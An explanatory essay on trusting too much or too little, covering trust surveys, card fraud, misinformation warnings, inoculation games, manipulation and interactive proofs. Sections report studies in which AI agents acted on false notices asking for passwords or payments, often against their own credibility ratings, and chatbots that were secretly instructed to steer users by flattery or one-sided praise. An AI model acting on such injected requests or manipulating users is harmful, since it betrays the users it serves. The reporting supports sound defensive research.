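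Butler and colleagues conclude that trusting too little costs far more than trusting too much, partly because the scale leaves more room for error in that direction. When the best answer is 6.6 on the 0-to-10 scale, a person can be at most 3.4 points too trusting, which they estimate would cost about 6%, but up to 6.6 points too distrustful, which would cost about 22%. They say the conclusion holds even in countries with little trust, although the two costs are about equal in their own estimates for Greece and Turkey.

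### Does trust cause the difference?

Income falls at the top of the scale mainly because of people who answered 10. In most countries few people give this answer, and those who do might be unusual in other ways. Butler and colleagues found that they differed in age from people who gave their country's median answer, but were similar in education, attitudes to risk and most other respects. In the countries with the least trust, income was already falling at 8 and 9.

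In a Swedish survey of 38,991 people, about 2,700 answered 10 on the trust scale. Income peaked among people who answered 9 and was about 7.7% lower among those who answered 10. The same rise and fall appeared among young and old, men and women, and city and country dwellers, so it didn't come from mixing groups with opposite patterns. But the fall occurs only at the last step of the scale, and people who choose the most extreme answer may differ in some way that the survey didn't record.

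Income may also affect trust. A well-paid person may meet more reliable people or find it easier to bear a loss. Butler and colleagues reply that this could explain why income rises with trust but not why it then falls.

They also tried a statistical remedy that replaces each person's answer with one that their income shouldn't have influenced. Trust tends to pass from parents to children, so they used the answers of emigrants' children. If a Spaniard's answer was at the 10th percentile in Spain, for example, they gave him the answer at the 10th percentile among children of Spanish emigrants in other European countries. Income then peaked at a trust score of 8.5, compared with 8.66 when they used people's own answers in the same kind of calculation.

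The remedy leaves in much of the influence it was meant to remove, because a person's own answer determines which percentile the researchers look up. If a pay rise makes the Spaniard more trusting, he moves to a higher percentile and so gets a higher replacement answer.

Better evidence comes from a laboratory trust game in an earlier version of their paper. Players were paired at random and earned income only from the game, so that income could not have shaped their beliefs at the start. Earnings again rose with trust and then fell. This supports the model, but it can't show that the same mechanism explains the incomes of 100,000 Europeans.

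Studies that follow people over time give some support to the rising part of the curve. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports Olga Stavrova and Daniel Ehlebracht's finding that trusting people in Germany and the United States had higher incomes up to nine years later, even after allowing for earlier income, education and health. A more recent study found no significant effect. Another study followed about 24,000 Americans for up to 32 years and found that distrustful people had a 10% to 13% higher death rate. Such studies rule out some forms of reverse causation, but other factors, such as living in a hard neighbourhood, could lower trust, income and life expectancy together.

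### Do trusting people get cheated more?

If too much trust lowers income, trusting people should get cheated more often. The European survey asked people how often in the last five years a bank or insurer had failed to offer them the best deal they were entitled to, a repairer had overcharged them, or a seller had passed off faulty second-hand goods or badly packed food. The share who reported at least one incident ranged from 22% for second-hand goods to over 40% for food.

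More trusting people reported being cheated less, but trust may not be the reason. People who discover they were cheated may become less trusting, and suspicious people may notice more cheating or suspect it where there was none. Butler and colleagues therefore looked for something that affects trust but doesn't depend on a person's experience as a customer, and chose how much freedom people's managers gave them at work. They argue that managers give more freedom to trustworthy employees, and that trustworthy people tend to assume others are trustworthy too.

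By this method, trust increased cheating in all four areas. A one-standard-deviation rise in trust, about 2.5 points, increased the measure of cheating by 62% of its average for second-hand goods and 122% for banks and insurers. These effects are surprisingly large, and they depend on the assumption that freedom at work is connected with being cheated only through trust. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that skilled workers may both have more freedom and be better at recognising a bad deal. They controlled for education and income, but this solves only part of the problem. The evidence that trusting people get cheated more is therefore weaker than the evidence that income varies with trust.

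The two errors also differ in how they affect other people. When a trusting investor is cheated, the venture has still produced something, even though the cheat keeps it, whereas nothing is produced when a distrustful investor keeps her money. Butler and colleagues think this is why more trusting countries tend to be richer, even at the highest levels of trust, although individuals can trust too much for their own good.

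### Why distrust is slow to correct itself

People often find out that they have trusted a cheat, but almost never that they have refused an honest partner. Like any learner that sees only the payoff from its own choice, a person who refuses would have to try trusting the partner to discover the mistake.

Psychologists can measure whether people trust too much or too little in a trust game by comparing what people expect of their partners with what the partners do. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two studies from 2009. A participant could keep $5 or give it to an anonymous partner, for whom it became $20. The partner could then return $10 or keep everything.

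| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of honest partners | 45% | 59% |
| Actual share of honest partners | 79% | 90% |
| Participants who gave the money | 64% | 56% |
| Participants who should have, by their own standards | 30% | 30% |

Giving the money pays on average if more than half of partners are honest. With 79% honest, giving returns an average of $7.90, so people who kept the $5 gave up an average of $2.90. In the second study, they gave up an average of $4.

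The last row of the table comes from a separate question, in which participants said what chance of winning they would need before they bet $5 to win $10. Most wanted a better chance than they thought their partner offered, yet many who would have refused a bet at those odds gave the money to their partner. People in these studies trusted too little given how their partners actually behaved, but too much given how they expected their partners to behave.

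Dunning and colleagues explain the extra trust as a social obligation, since keeping the money would imply that the partner is dishonest. Making the decision private did not reduce trust, so people weren't just trying to look good. In another pair of studies, participants played both the trust game and a game with the same payoffs in which the two players chose simultaneously. Between 56% and 63% trusted their partner in the trust game, but only 31% to 36% took the equivalent risk in the simultaneous game, even though their expectations of the partner were only somewhat lower. When the researchers later explained that the games were largely equivalent, many participants were puzzled.

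This reluctance to insult people may partly explain why people doubt headlines more readily than they doubt people they meet. An adversary can also exploit it. Dunning and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure can make it harder, rather than easier, for clients to reject the advice, because a refusal now suggests that the adviser is insincere.

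In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested whether one-sided experience keeps people cynical. As Dean describes in *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of people and decided for each one whether to trust the person with €7.50, which would then grow to €30. One group never learned how the people in the videos behaved. A second group learned this only about the people they had trusted, as in ordinary life, and a third learned it about everyone.

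Participants expected 52% of the people in the videos to be honest, but 80% were. The third group raised its estimate to 71% by the end and handed over the money about 70% of the time. The other two groups stayed too pessimistic.

The second group's result is more surprising. Anyone in it who trusted just a third of the people would have seen about 19 outcomes, enough to notice that most were honest. They may have credited the good outcomes to their own judgement. If they thought they had picked out the honest people, they would have had no reason to think better of those they had turned down. This would have been a mistake, since people are poor judges of strangers.

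Another explanation is that people underestimate others' trustworthiness as a precaution. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* mentions this idea, which is based on the theory that evolution favours whichever error does less harm. Paying participants for accurate estimates didn't make them less pessimistic, but giving them full information did, so ignorance seems to be at least part of the cause.

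The pattern also appears outside student samples. Fetchenhauer and colleagues describe 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank. In every one, the managers underestimated their partners' honesty by at least 15%. Across many studies, about three quarters of partners return the money.

These figures apply to partners an experimenter has assigned. Swindlers choose their victims, so the share of honest people among strangers who approach someone with an offer may be far below 75%. The trust game shows that people underestimate how trustworthy the average stranger is, but it doesn't show that they should trust a stranger who seeks them out.

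Too much trust may also go uncorrected when the victim doesn't discover the deception. Investors with Bernard Madoff, who paid old clients with new clients' money, had no bad results to learn from until the scheme collapsed. Distrust always has this problem, because people who turn away an honest person don't find out that the person was honest. One remedy is to accept some doubtful offers that would do little harm if they turned out to be dishonest.

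### How much card fraud should a shop accept?

Companies that take card payments have to choose deliberately how much to trust. In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, the finance writer McKenzie roughly estimates that purchases made with stolen card details cost the world $10 billion to $20 billion a year. US law limits the cardholder's loss to $50, and banks usually waive even that. The bank recovers the money from the company that processed the payment, which recovers it from the shop. In most cases, the shop therefore bears the loss and treats it as a cost of business, like rent.

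A shop could end this kind of fraud by requiring customers to buy in person, but that would exclude most customers as well as criminal gangs abroad. Even a milder check, such as asking for a billing address to compare with the bank's records, loses some sales, because every extra box on a payment form makes some customers give up. Letting people buy without an account brings in more sales and more fraud. McKenzie argues that a fraud manager who aimed for zero fraud would be as foolish as a marketing manager who aimed to spend nothing on marketing.

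The threshold formula shows that a shop with a higher profit margin should be less strict about which orders it accepts. Suppose two shops each receive an order for $100. One sells software that costs it $10 to supply, so it gains $90 if the customer is honest and loses $10 if the customer is a thief. It should accept the order if the chance that the customer is honest is at least 10%. The other sells game consoles that cost it $90, so it gains $10 from an honest customer and loses $90 to a thief. It should accept only if the chance is at least 90%. McKenzie observes that sellers of software and video games put up with a lot of fraud, while sellers of expensive electronics may hold a first order until they have spoken to the buyer.

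McKenzie's title is arguably misleading. Fraud does the shop no good, and if the shop could stop one more thief at no cost and without troubling any honest customer, it should. But only so much prevention is worth paying for, and some fraud remains as a result. McKenzie's own reasoning supports this reading, since he justifies tolerating fraud only by what it would cost to prevent.

A shop that regards some level of fraud as optimal may keep accepting that level even after better technology has lowered the optimum by making checks cheaper or more accurate.

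The level of fraud that is best for the shop may be too high for everybody else. The cardholder still has to notice the theft and report it, and the shop has no reason to take that trouble into account. McKenzie makes a similar point about identity theft, where a company can take risks while other people bear the losses, and he sees a role for regulation there. He extends the main argument to governments. A state that made benefit fraud or tax evasion impossible would have to put honest people through checks that cost more than the fraud, though few politicians would want to say so.

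Shops know much less about their false rejections than about their fraud losses. A cardholder usually complains about a payment he didn't make, so the shop eventually hears of the fraud, but an honest customer whose payment it declines may simply buy elsewhere. Estimates of how many good orders shops turn away therefore depend on guesses about how many declined customers were honest and how many of those later paid in some other way. Companies that sell fraud-screening software benefit from high estimates, so their figures are a poor basis for deciding how strict to be. A shop can get a better figure by approving a small random sample of the orders it would normally decline and seeing how many turn out to be fraudulent. It would lose some money on these orders, but it would get the information that only the third group had in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment.

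## Do warnings and training sharpen judgement or only add suspicion?

Researchers who test defences against deception often check whether people believe fewer falsehoods after a warning or a course, but not whether they still believe as many truths. If belief in falsehoods drops, people may have become better at telling true from false, or only more suspicious of everything. In the invented example below, a reader judges equal numbers of true and false headlines.

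| | False headlines believed | True headlines believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 95% | 1.1 |
| After a warning | 40% | 81% | 1.1 |
| After a useful course | 40% | 95% | 1.9 |

The warning only made the reader's threshold stricter, but a study that counted only false headlines would find it as good as the course. If 95 of every 100 headlines she normally sees are true, the warning keeps her from believing one or two false ones and makes her reject about 13 more true ones.

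Subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't solve the problem. The gap between the percentages of true and false headlines she believes grows from 25 to 41 points after the warning, although her ability to tell them apart hasn't changed. She believed nearly every true headline at first, so a slightly stricter threshold made her reject few of them but a larger share of the false ones.

A better method uses the whole rating scale, such as 1 to 7. Researchers treat each rating as a possible threshold and count how many true and false headlines reach it. They use these counts to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen true headline is rated higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A person who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Someone who becomes equally suspicious of all headlines keeps roughly the same score.

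### Fact-checks, tips and news about false news

In 2022 researchers tested three common remedies for misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page. Some saw fact-checks, some saw tips for judging the news, some saw news coverage of misinformation, and a control group saw none of these. The researchers wrote two versions of each remedy, hoping that one would cause less general distrust. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones that the researchers had made up.

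The table shows how far average ratings fell in the United States, compared with the control group, on a four-point scale.

| What people saw | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that blames whoever made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-check that concentrates on the claim | 0.37 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting false news | 0.14 | No clear change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No clear change | 0.10 |
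| News coverage of misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| The same, adding that misinformation is rare | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The fact-checks did best, lowering belief in the false statements at least three times as much as belief in the true ones. News coverage that only warned about misinformation lowered belief in both almost equally. In Poland, both kinds of fact-check again lowered belief in falsehoods, but four of the six approaches also lowered belief in true statements, including the fact-check that had seemed harmless in the United States. None of the six had a clear effect in Hong Kong, where the participants were much younger. The versions designed to cause less distrust did not reliably do so.

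The researchers also subtracted people's ratings of false statements from their ratings of true ones. On this measure, only the American fact-checks clearly helped, and the alarming news coverage in Poland made people worse at telling true from false. The measure has the weakness described above, so even the American result doesn't fully prove that people got better at telling the two apart. Five statements are also too few to test judgement well. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the harm had disappeared.

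*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) notes that people often keep drawing conclusions from a false story even after someone has corrected it. This is one reason psychologists have tried to prepare people for falsehoods before they encounter them.

### Games that teach the tricks

According to inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s, exposure to a weak dose of a misleading argument can help people resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine helps the body resist a virus. The best-known application is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players try to win followers and credibility by spreading misinformation, and they learn six techniques for doing so, such as using emotional language, setting up fake accounts and spreading conspiracy theories.

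Early studies found that people rated false headlines as less reliable after playing the game Bad News. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. Where the true and false headlines were comparable, players became more inclined to call any headline false, but no better at telling true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that this could do more harm than good. For instance, a person who stops believing that COVID-19 vaccines work may be harmed more than one who believes that 5G towers cause the disease.

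Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, list results from many trials of Bad News. The table gives four of them as Cohen's d, the measure of difference used earlier for news ratings.

| Participants | Gain in discrimination | Gain in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| About 14,000 online players | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| The players in a trial of 198 people, some of whom did not play | 0.09 | 0.47 |
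| 1,216 online players | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| 1,002 people from Indian universities | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Seabrooke and colleagues discount the gain in the largest trial. Its true headlines came from stories the media had covered so heavily that players were already almost certain of them, while the researchers had made up the false ones. Players could hardly have rated the true headlines any higher, so the trial was a poor test of discrimination.

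In the Indian trial, everybody saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the trial with 150 people of Indian nationality and gave about half of them the sets in reverse order. The average discrimination score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and suspicion did not change significantly either. But this trial could easily have missed a small improvement. It also kept the original headlines, with only two true ones in each set, so one unusual headline could have affected the result.

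A player might learn the tricks and still judge no better. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that the game concentrates on false news, while good judgement also requires recognising true news. The tricks aren't unique to false news, since coverage in reputable newspapers can be highly polarised too. A reader who treats polarised language as a sign of falsehood will reject some accurate reports. People also judge headlines better than chance when they think they are guessing, so explicit rules may be a poor substitute for the knowledge they already use.

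Practice with feedback is a possible remedy. In a later trial with 2,558 people, players who also did feedback exercises after the game improved their discrimination by 0.06, and their suspicion rose by 0.16. Those who only played the game showed no clear gain in discrimination, and their suspicion rose by 0.35. In another trial with feedback, with 882 people, discrimination improved by 0.19 and players became slightly less suspicious. The benefit came mainly from players recognising more of the real news.

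Seabrooke and colleagues call these gains negligible, and the gains are certainly small, but feedback did improve people's judgement. People can learn from feedback that they have just rejected a true story, which they seldom learn from everyday experience.

### The designers' reply

A larger analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Sander van der Linden, one of the psychologists behind Bad News, took part in the analysis. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls it a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis.

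The rebuttal hasn't settled the matter. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also uses signal detection theory, to analyse combined individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. In this analysis, inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter but not more accurate.

Both large analyses separate discrimination from suspicion, so the dispute isn't over whether to do that. Results can depend on which experiments an analysis includes and how it combines them, and the trials of Bad News differ a great deal. A trial can make a game look better than it is if its true headlines are nearly certain or its second test is easier than its first. Most of the individual results that Seabrooke and colleagues list suggest that Bad News improves discrimination slightly at best. Videos may do better, and the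 critics' original reanalysis didn't cover them.

In the analysis of 30 experiments, one measure, paying people, improved discrimination without adding suspicion. Payment gives people no information about which headlines are true, so the participants probably had knowledge they weren't using. Reminding people to think about accuracy had no significant effect. Neither did feedback, in contrast to the later game trials.

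### Phishing and false notices

Employers use similar training against phishing, in which criminals send messages that imitate a bank or colleague to obtain passwords or money. In a study published in 2025, researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Training lowered the share who fell for them by less than 2 percentage points. All the test messages were fake, so the study couldn't show whether trained employees also ignored more genuine ones. But the training can't have added much suspicion either, because far more people would then have rejected the fakes.

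*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, programs that can take actions on a user's behalf, with both false and genuine messages. The researchers wrote 196 false notices asking the reader to do things such as disclose a password, make a payment or change an appointment, and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Five AI models rated each notice's credibility, and a user then asked them to act on it with simulated tools. The table shows how often each model acted on the notices, with and without a warning about misinformation.

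| Model | False notices: no warning | False notices: warning | Genuine notices: no warning | Genuine notices: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

With Gemini, the warning prevented three quarters of the harmful actions but also nearly half of the useful ones. The model's actions became more cautious and slightly less discriminating, with d′, calculated from its refusals, falling from about 1.8 to 1.4. Testing only false notices would have made the warning look highly successful, because the loss of useful actions would not have been measured.

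With the same warning, the models' credibility ratings better distinguished trustworthy notices from untrustworthy ones. Their actions were not as selective, because the models often acted against their own ratings. Without a warning, they carried out the harmful request for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model.

Asking for a rating itself helped prevent harmful actions, which rose by 15 percentage points on average when Kanaan and colleagues left out this step. Gemini's rose from 29% to 48%. Longer warnings that included examples of misleading messages did no better than the simple warning.

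They also trained two of the models to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones. The models then took fewer harmful actions on real scams and false claims that weren't in the training data. But the protection was weaker when the models didn't rate the message first, and the training also reduced useful actions, by an amount that differed between the two models.

### Warnings about persuasive AI

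A warning can also prepare people for a conversation with an AI model that is trying to change their minds. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The model discussed housing policy in one experiment and one of fifteen political questions in the other, usually arguing against the participant's existing view. Some participants first read a short notice that AI models can be told to persuade and may present only one side of an issue.

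Without the notice, people moved an average of about 8 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale. The notice cut this movement by 48%. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no clear difference, so people evidently don't need to know exactly what a speaker wants to resist being persuaded.

Orchinik and Rand found that people's general trust in generative AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100 after the warning, which was not a significant change. They take this as a sign that the warning was at least partly selective. However, they didn't measure whether people also became less willing to believe accurate information. Every participant talked to a model set up to persuade them, so there was no balanced or honest model for comparison.

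This matters because some of the model's arguments may have been good. The political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, and a person who ignored a sound argument because of the warning made a false rejection. Other research has found that talking with AI can lead people to give up conspiracy theories. If the warning also halved that effect, it would protect false beliefs as well as true ones. Orchinik and Rand recommend testing next whether it does.

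Other researchers have tried warning people during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a model with secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. After the model's third reply, about half of them saw a notice that the model might be manipulative. From then on, labels marked replies that used manipulative tactics, and people could click to see the exact words, the name of the tactic and the motive behind it.

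People with the labels moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people without them. They also had less trust in the model's good intentions, averaging 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 in the other group. The distrust was deserved here, but no group talked to an honest model, so the experiment can't show whether the labels would have lowered trust in one too.

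The labels were also unusually accurate. They came from the model's own plan, in which it chose a tactic before writing each reply, and a real manipulator would not share its plan. When Smith and colleagues had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with two human judges barely more often than chance. The judges agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction therefore shows what very accurate labels could do, but no tool that sees only the conversation has yet been shown to produce them.

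### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that works from the text alone. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot. At ten points the chatbot tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or praising one hotel at length while giving another a single dull sentence. People could flag any message that seemed manipulative. In some groups, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation.

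| Group | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| The same, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the live warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. The favoured hotel was more expensive and had lower ratings, but half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who received this warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that the other methods work, but it doesn't support the idea that people need to write down their thoughts to resist.

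Across all five groups, 80% of people didn't flag a single steered message. The group that resisted best neither flagged more of these messages than the others nor reported more manipulation afterwards. Flattery was particularly effective, as people flagged it 4% of the time and followed the suggestion 77% of the time. Some people may have noticed more than they flagged, but the results suggest that a course shouldn't be judged only by whether people can name the tricks.

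The warning tool distinguished manipulation from ordinary help fairly well. In the group with dismissible warnings, it flagged about 87% of the messages that were meant to steer people and about 23% of the rest, which is a d′ of about 1.9. People can use such a tool to make better choices without becoming better judges. But the percentages in the table cover only steered suggestions, so they don't show whether the false alarms also led people to turn down good advice.

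### When is extra doubt worth having?

A warning that adds only suspicion can still be worthwhile. Suppose it lowers acceptance of deceptive offers by a share a and acceptance of honest offers by a share b. With the same symbols as before for the base rate p, the loss from a deception L and the gain from an honest offer G, the warning pays when

paL > (1 − p)bG.

For Gemini-3.6-Flash, a was 0.22 and b was 0.41. The table shows how large the loss from a harmful action must be, compared with the gain from a useful one, before the warning is worth having.

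| Share of notices that are false | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 185 times the gain |
| 10% | 17 times the gain |
| 50% | 1.9 times the gain |

An agent that handles large payments could easily meet the first condition, since one fraudulent transfer may do far more harm than 185 delayed errands. An agent that mostly updates a calendar probably wouldn't meet it. For the invented newsreader at the start, with 5% of headlines false, the warning is worth having only if believing a false headline does about nine times as much harm as believing a true one does good. That might be the case for a few headlines about medicines, but not for most political gossip.

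For everyday news, fact-checks and feedback are more promising than general alarms because they have sometimes reduced belief in falsehoods without reducing belief in truths as much. For high-risk requests, it makes sense to warn people or agents about those requests specifically. If only 1% of all notices are false but 30% of those asking for a password are, a warning shown only on password requests, with the same effects as it had on Gemini, is worthwhile once the loss exceeds about four times the gain. The agent can still act on the other notices.

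## Can the rate of being deceived be brought close to zero?

People can avoid every deceptive offer by refusing all offers, but they then lose every honest one too. Refusing everything doesn't even protect them from every adversary, because some adversaries gain when people do nothing. For example, the maker of a harmful product may be content if customers distrust all research on it, including the studies that found the harm. Getting the rate of deception close to zero can also mean losing most honest offers. In an earlier example, accepting only 1% of deceptive offers meant refusing 63% of honest ones.

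A near-zero rate is therefore worth having only if most honest claims still get through.

### Refusing arguments one cannot fault

Some people refuse only clever arguments for strange conclusions. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right, then finding the rebuttals obviously right, and then the replies to the rebuttals. This stopped when he read other fringe authors. Each seemed to have proved his case, but their theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If somebody shows him a good argument against them, he will agree that it makes sense but keep his opinion.

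Alexander defends this policy with Bayes' rule. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true. His d′ for such arguments is zero, so he should keep his prior belief. But he goes too far when he refuses to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right. Suppose he gives a fringe theory a 1% chance, and arguments in this field convince him 95% of the time when they are true and 90% when they are false. Being convinced should then raise his estimate slightly, to just under 1.1%.

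He follows the policy only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people need it far more widely, because a skilled talker could otherwise argue them into anything. But the policy also makes them reject good arguments for unfamiliar truths. He notes that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird. He also thinks only people without this defence can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

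The policy is safe only if the beliefs it protects are sound. A law student who commented on the essay gave the example of Buck v. Bell, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law. Eugenicists had legal and scientific arguments that convinced almost everyone involved, and Pierce Butler was the only justice to dissent. He may have been refusing a clever argument for a terrible conclusion, but he gave no reasons. Someone who deferred to the leading experts of the day would have sided with the majority.

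### Shutting out, removing and confusing the adversary

An adversary may also corrupt the experts. Habryka (2025), in *Paranoia*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from Akerlof's market for used cars. A buyer who can hire an honest inspector has little to fear, but the salesman might also own the inspection business and another business that certifies inspectors. Habryka says that nobody really knows what to do against an opponent who predicts and subverts every method of finding the truth. In practice, he thinks, people respond by shutting out information, removing suspects, and becoming unpredictable.

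A general who thinks the enemy has compromised his spies may ignore all their reports. Habryka stopped listening to the US Centers for Disease Control early in the COVID-19 pandemic because he believed it was lying about masks. He was sure it still had many good scientists, but he couldn't tell which ones they were. Institutions also shut out information when they accept only official figures. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams concluded that the enemy had about 600,000 combatants, not the 250,000 previously assumed. A colleague rejected even his more cautious figure of 500,000 because it wasn't official, and a conference settled on 299,000. Accepting only official figures makes it hard for outsiders to slip in false numbers, but it also makes any errors in the official ones harder to correct.

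Removing suspects has a similar drawback. Suppose 20 of an organisation's 1,000 employees are disloyal, and a screening identifies 70% of them while wrongly accusing 5% of the rest. The organisation dismisses 14 disloyal employees and 49 loyal ones. The six disloyal employees who remain are the best at hiding. Habryka's main example is the American hunt for communists after 1947, which ruined innocent people, although the country did have Soviet spies. He thinks the new head of a dysfunctional organisation may be right to dismiss nearly everyone who has absorbed its adversarial culture, but he warns against purging so hard that only "competent schemers" are left.

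As an example of unpredictability, Habryka cites Richard Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war. A commenter objected that this was a threat and had little to do with deception, and Habryka agreed that the example wasn't ideal. Random play protects a rock-paper-scissors player, but people who try to behave randomly usually fall into patterns. Unpredictability may also come with worse learning. Reed and colleagues had volunteers play a game in which the best choice kept changing. The more paranoid volunteers expected more changes and chose less predictably, and people with paranoia had a harder time learning as circumstances changed. That doesn't show that deliberate unpredictability has the same effect.

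A follow-up, *Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025), explains why these responses might work. A manipulator has to gather information about the victim, simulate the victim's reactions, and search for something to show the victim that will produce the desired action. Each response makes some part of this harder. One commenter pointed out that erratic behaviour can backfire against an opponent who already has a complete model of the victim, since the erratic act may be what the opponent wanted. A person in this position does better to stick to a few routine actions. The attacks on the Go program KataGo support this advice, because they worked by steering it into unusual positions.

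Habryka considers the three responses mostly appropriate against competent adversaries, though far from optimal. He concedes that his list doesn't cover many of the most effective ways to help people tell honest claims from deceptive ones, such as independent auditors, networks of trust and randomised experiments.

### Proofs that a cheat cannot fake

In some cases a person can reduce the chance of being deceived almost to zero without rejecting honest claims. Suppose a woman who cannot see colour has two balls that feel identical. A friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. He then has to say whether she swapped them.

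He will always be right if the balls differ in colour, but if they are identical he can only guess, and he will be right half of the time. The chance that a cheat passes 20 rounds is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Another 20 rounds would reduce it to about one in a trillion. An honest friend passes every round, so she can demand as many as she likes without ever rejecting him wrongly.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof between a prover, who makes the claim, and a verifier, who tests it. The test works only if the prover can't see the verifier's coin tosses before he answers. It also proves only that he can tell the balls apart, which he might do by a scratch she hadn't noticed.

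The same approach works for calculations that the verifier could never carry out. Suppose a prover claims to have added up the values of a formula for every way of setting its inputs to 0 or 1. A formula with 50 inputs has more than a million billion such values. A formula with two inputs, 2x + y + 3xy, shows the method. Its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9, but the prover says 10.

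1. The verifier asks him to add up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x open. The right answer is 7x + 1. She checks that the results for x = 0 and x = 1 add up to his total. The right answer would give 1 + 8 = 9, so he has to send something false, such as 8x + 1, which gives 10.
2. She picks a random whole number for x between 1 and a million, say 5. His expression gives 41, and he must now defend this as the sum of the formula's values for x = 5. The true sum is 36. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line matches the true one for at most one of the million numbers.
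3. She asks for the formula with x = 5 and y left open, which is 10 + 16y. To reach 41, he has to send another false line, such as 10 + 21y.
4. She picks a random y, say 7, and calculates the formula herself. It gives 122, while his line gives 157, so she has caught him.

His chance of escaping detection was at most two in a million. For a similar formula with 50 inputs, she needs only 50 exchanges and one calculation of her own, and his chance is at most 50 in a million. She can lower that chance further by picking her numbers from a wider range.

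In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that this approach extends to every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the solution takes. On all these problems, a verifier limited to polynomial time can check a prover with unlimited computing power. They include working out who wins many board games on boards of any size, provided that the games can't last too long. The prover's greater intelligence doesn't help him cheat, because the bound on his chances holds for every strategy.

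### Mathematics checked by machine

A mathematician can also write out a proof in such detail that a simple program can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains how this works in Lean, a programming language that began as a tool for verifying software. A small part of the system, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

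Such checks have become essential because AI models now write proofs that are too long for people to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, that was about 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the 1970s. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large table, but the two companies proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the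 size of the table. Both proofs came with Lean versions, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers a much higher standard of certainty than mathematicians normally require of a published paper.

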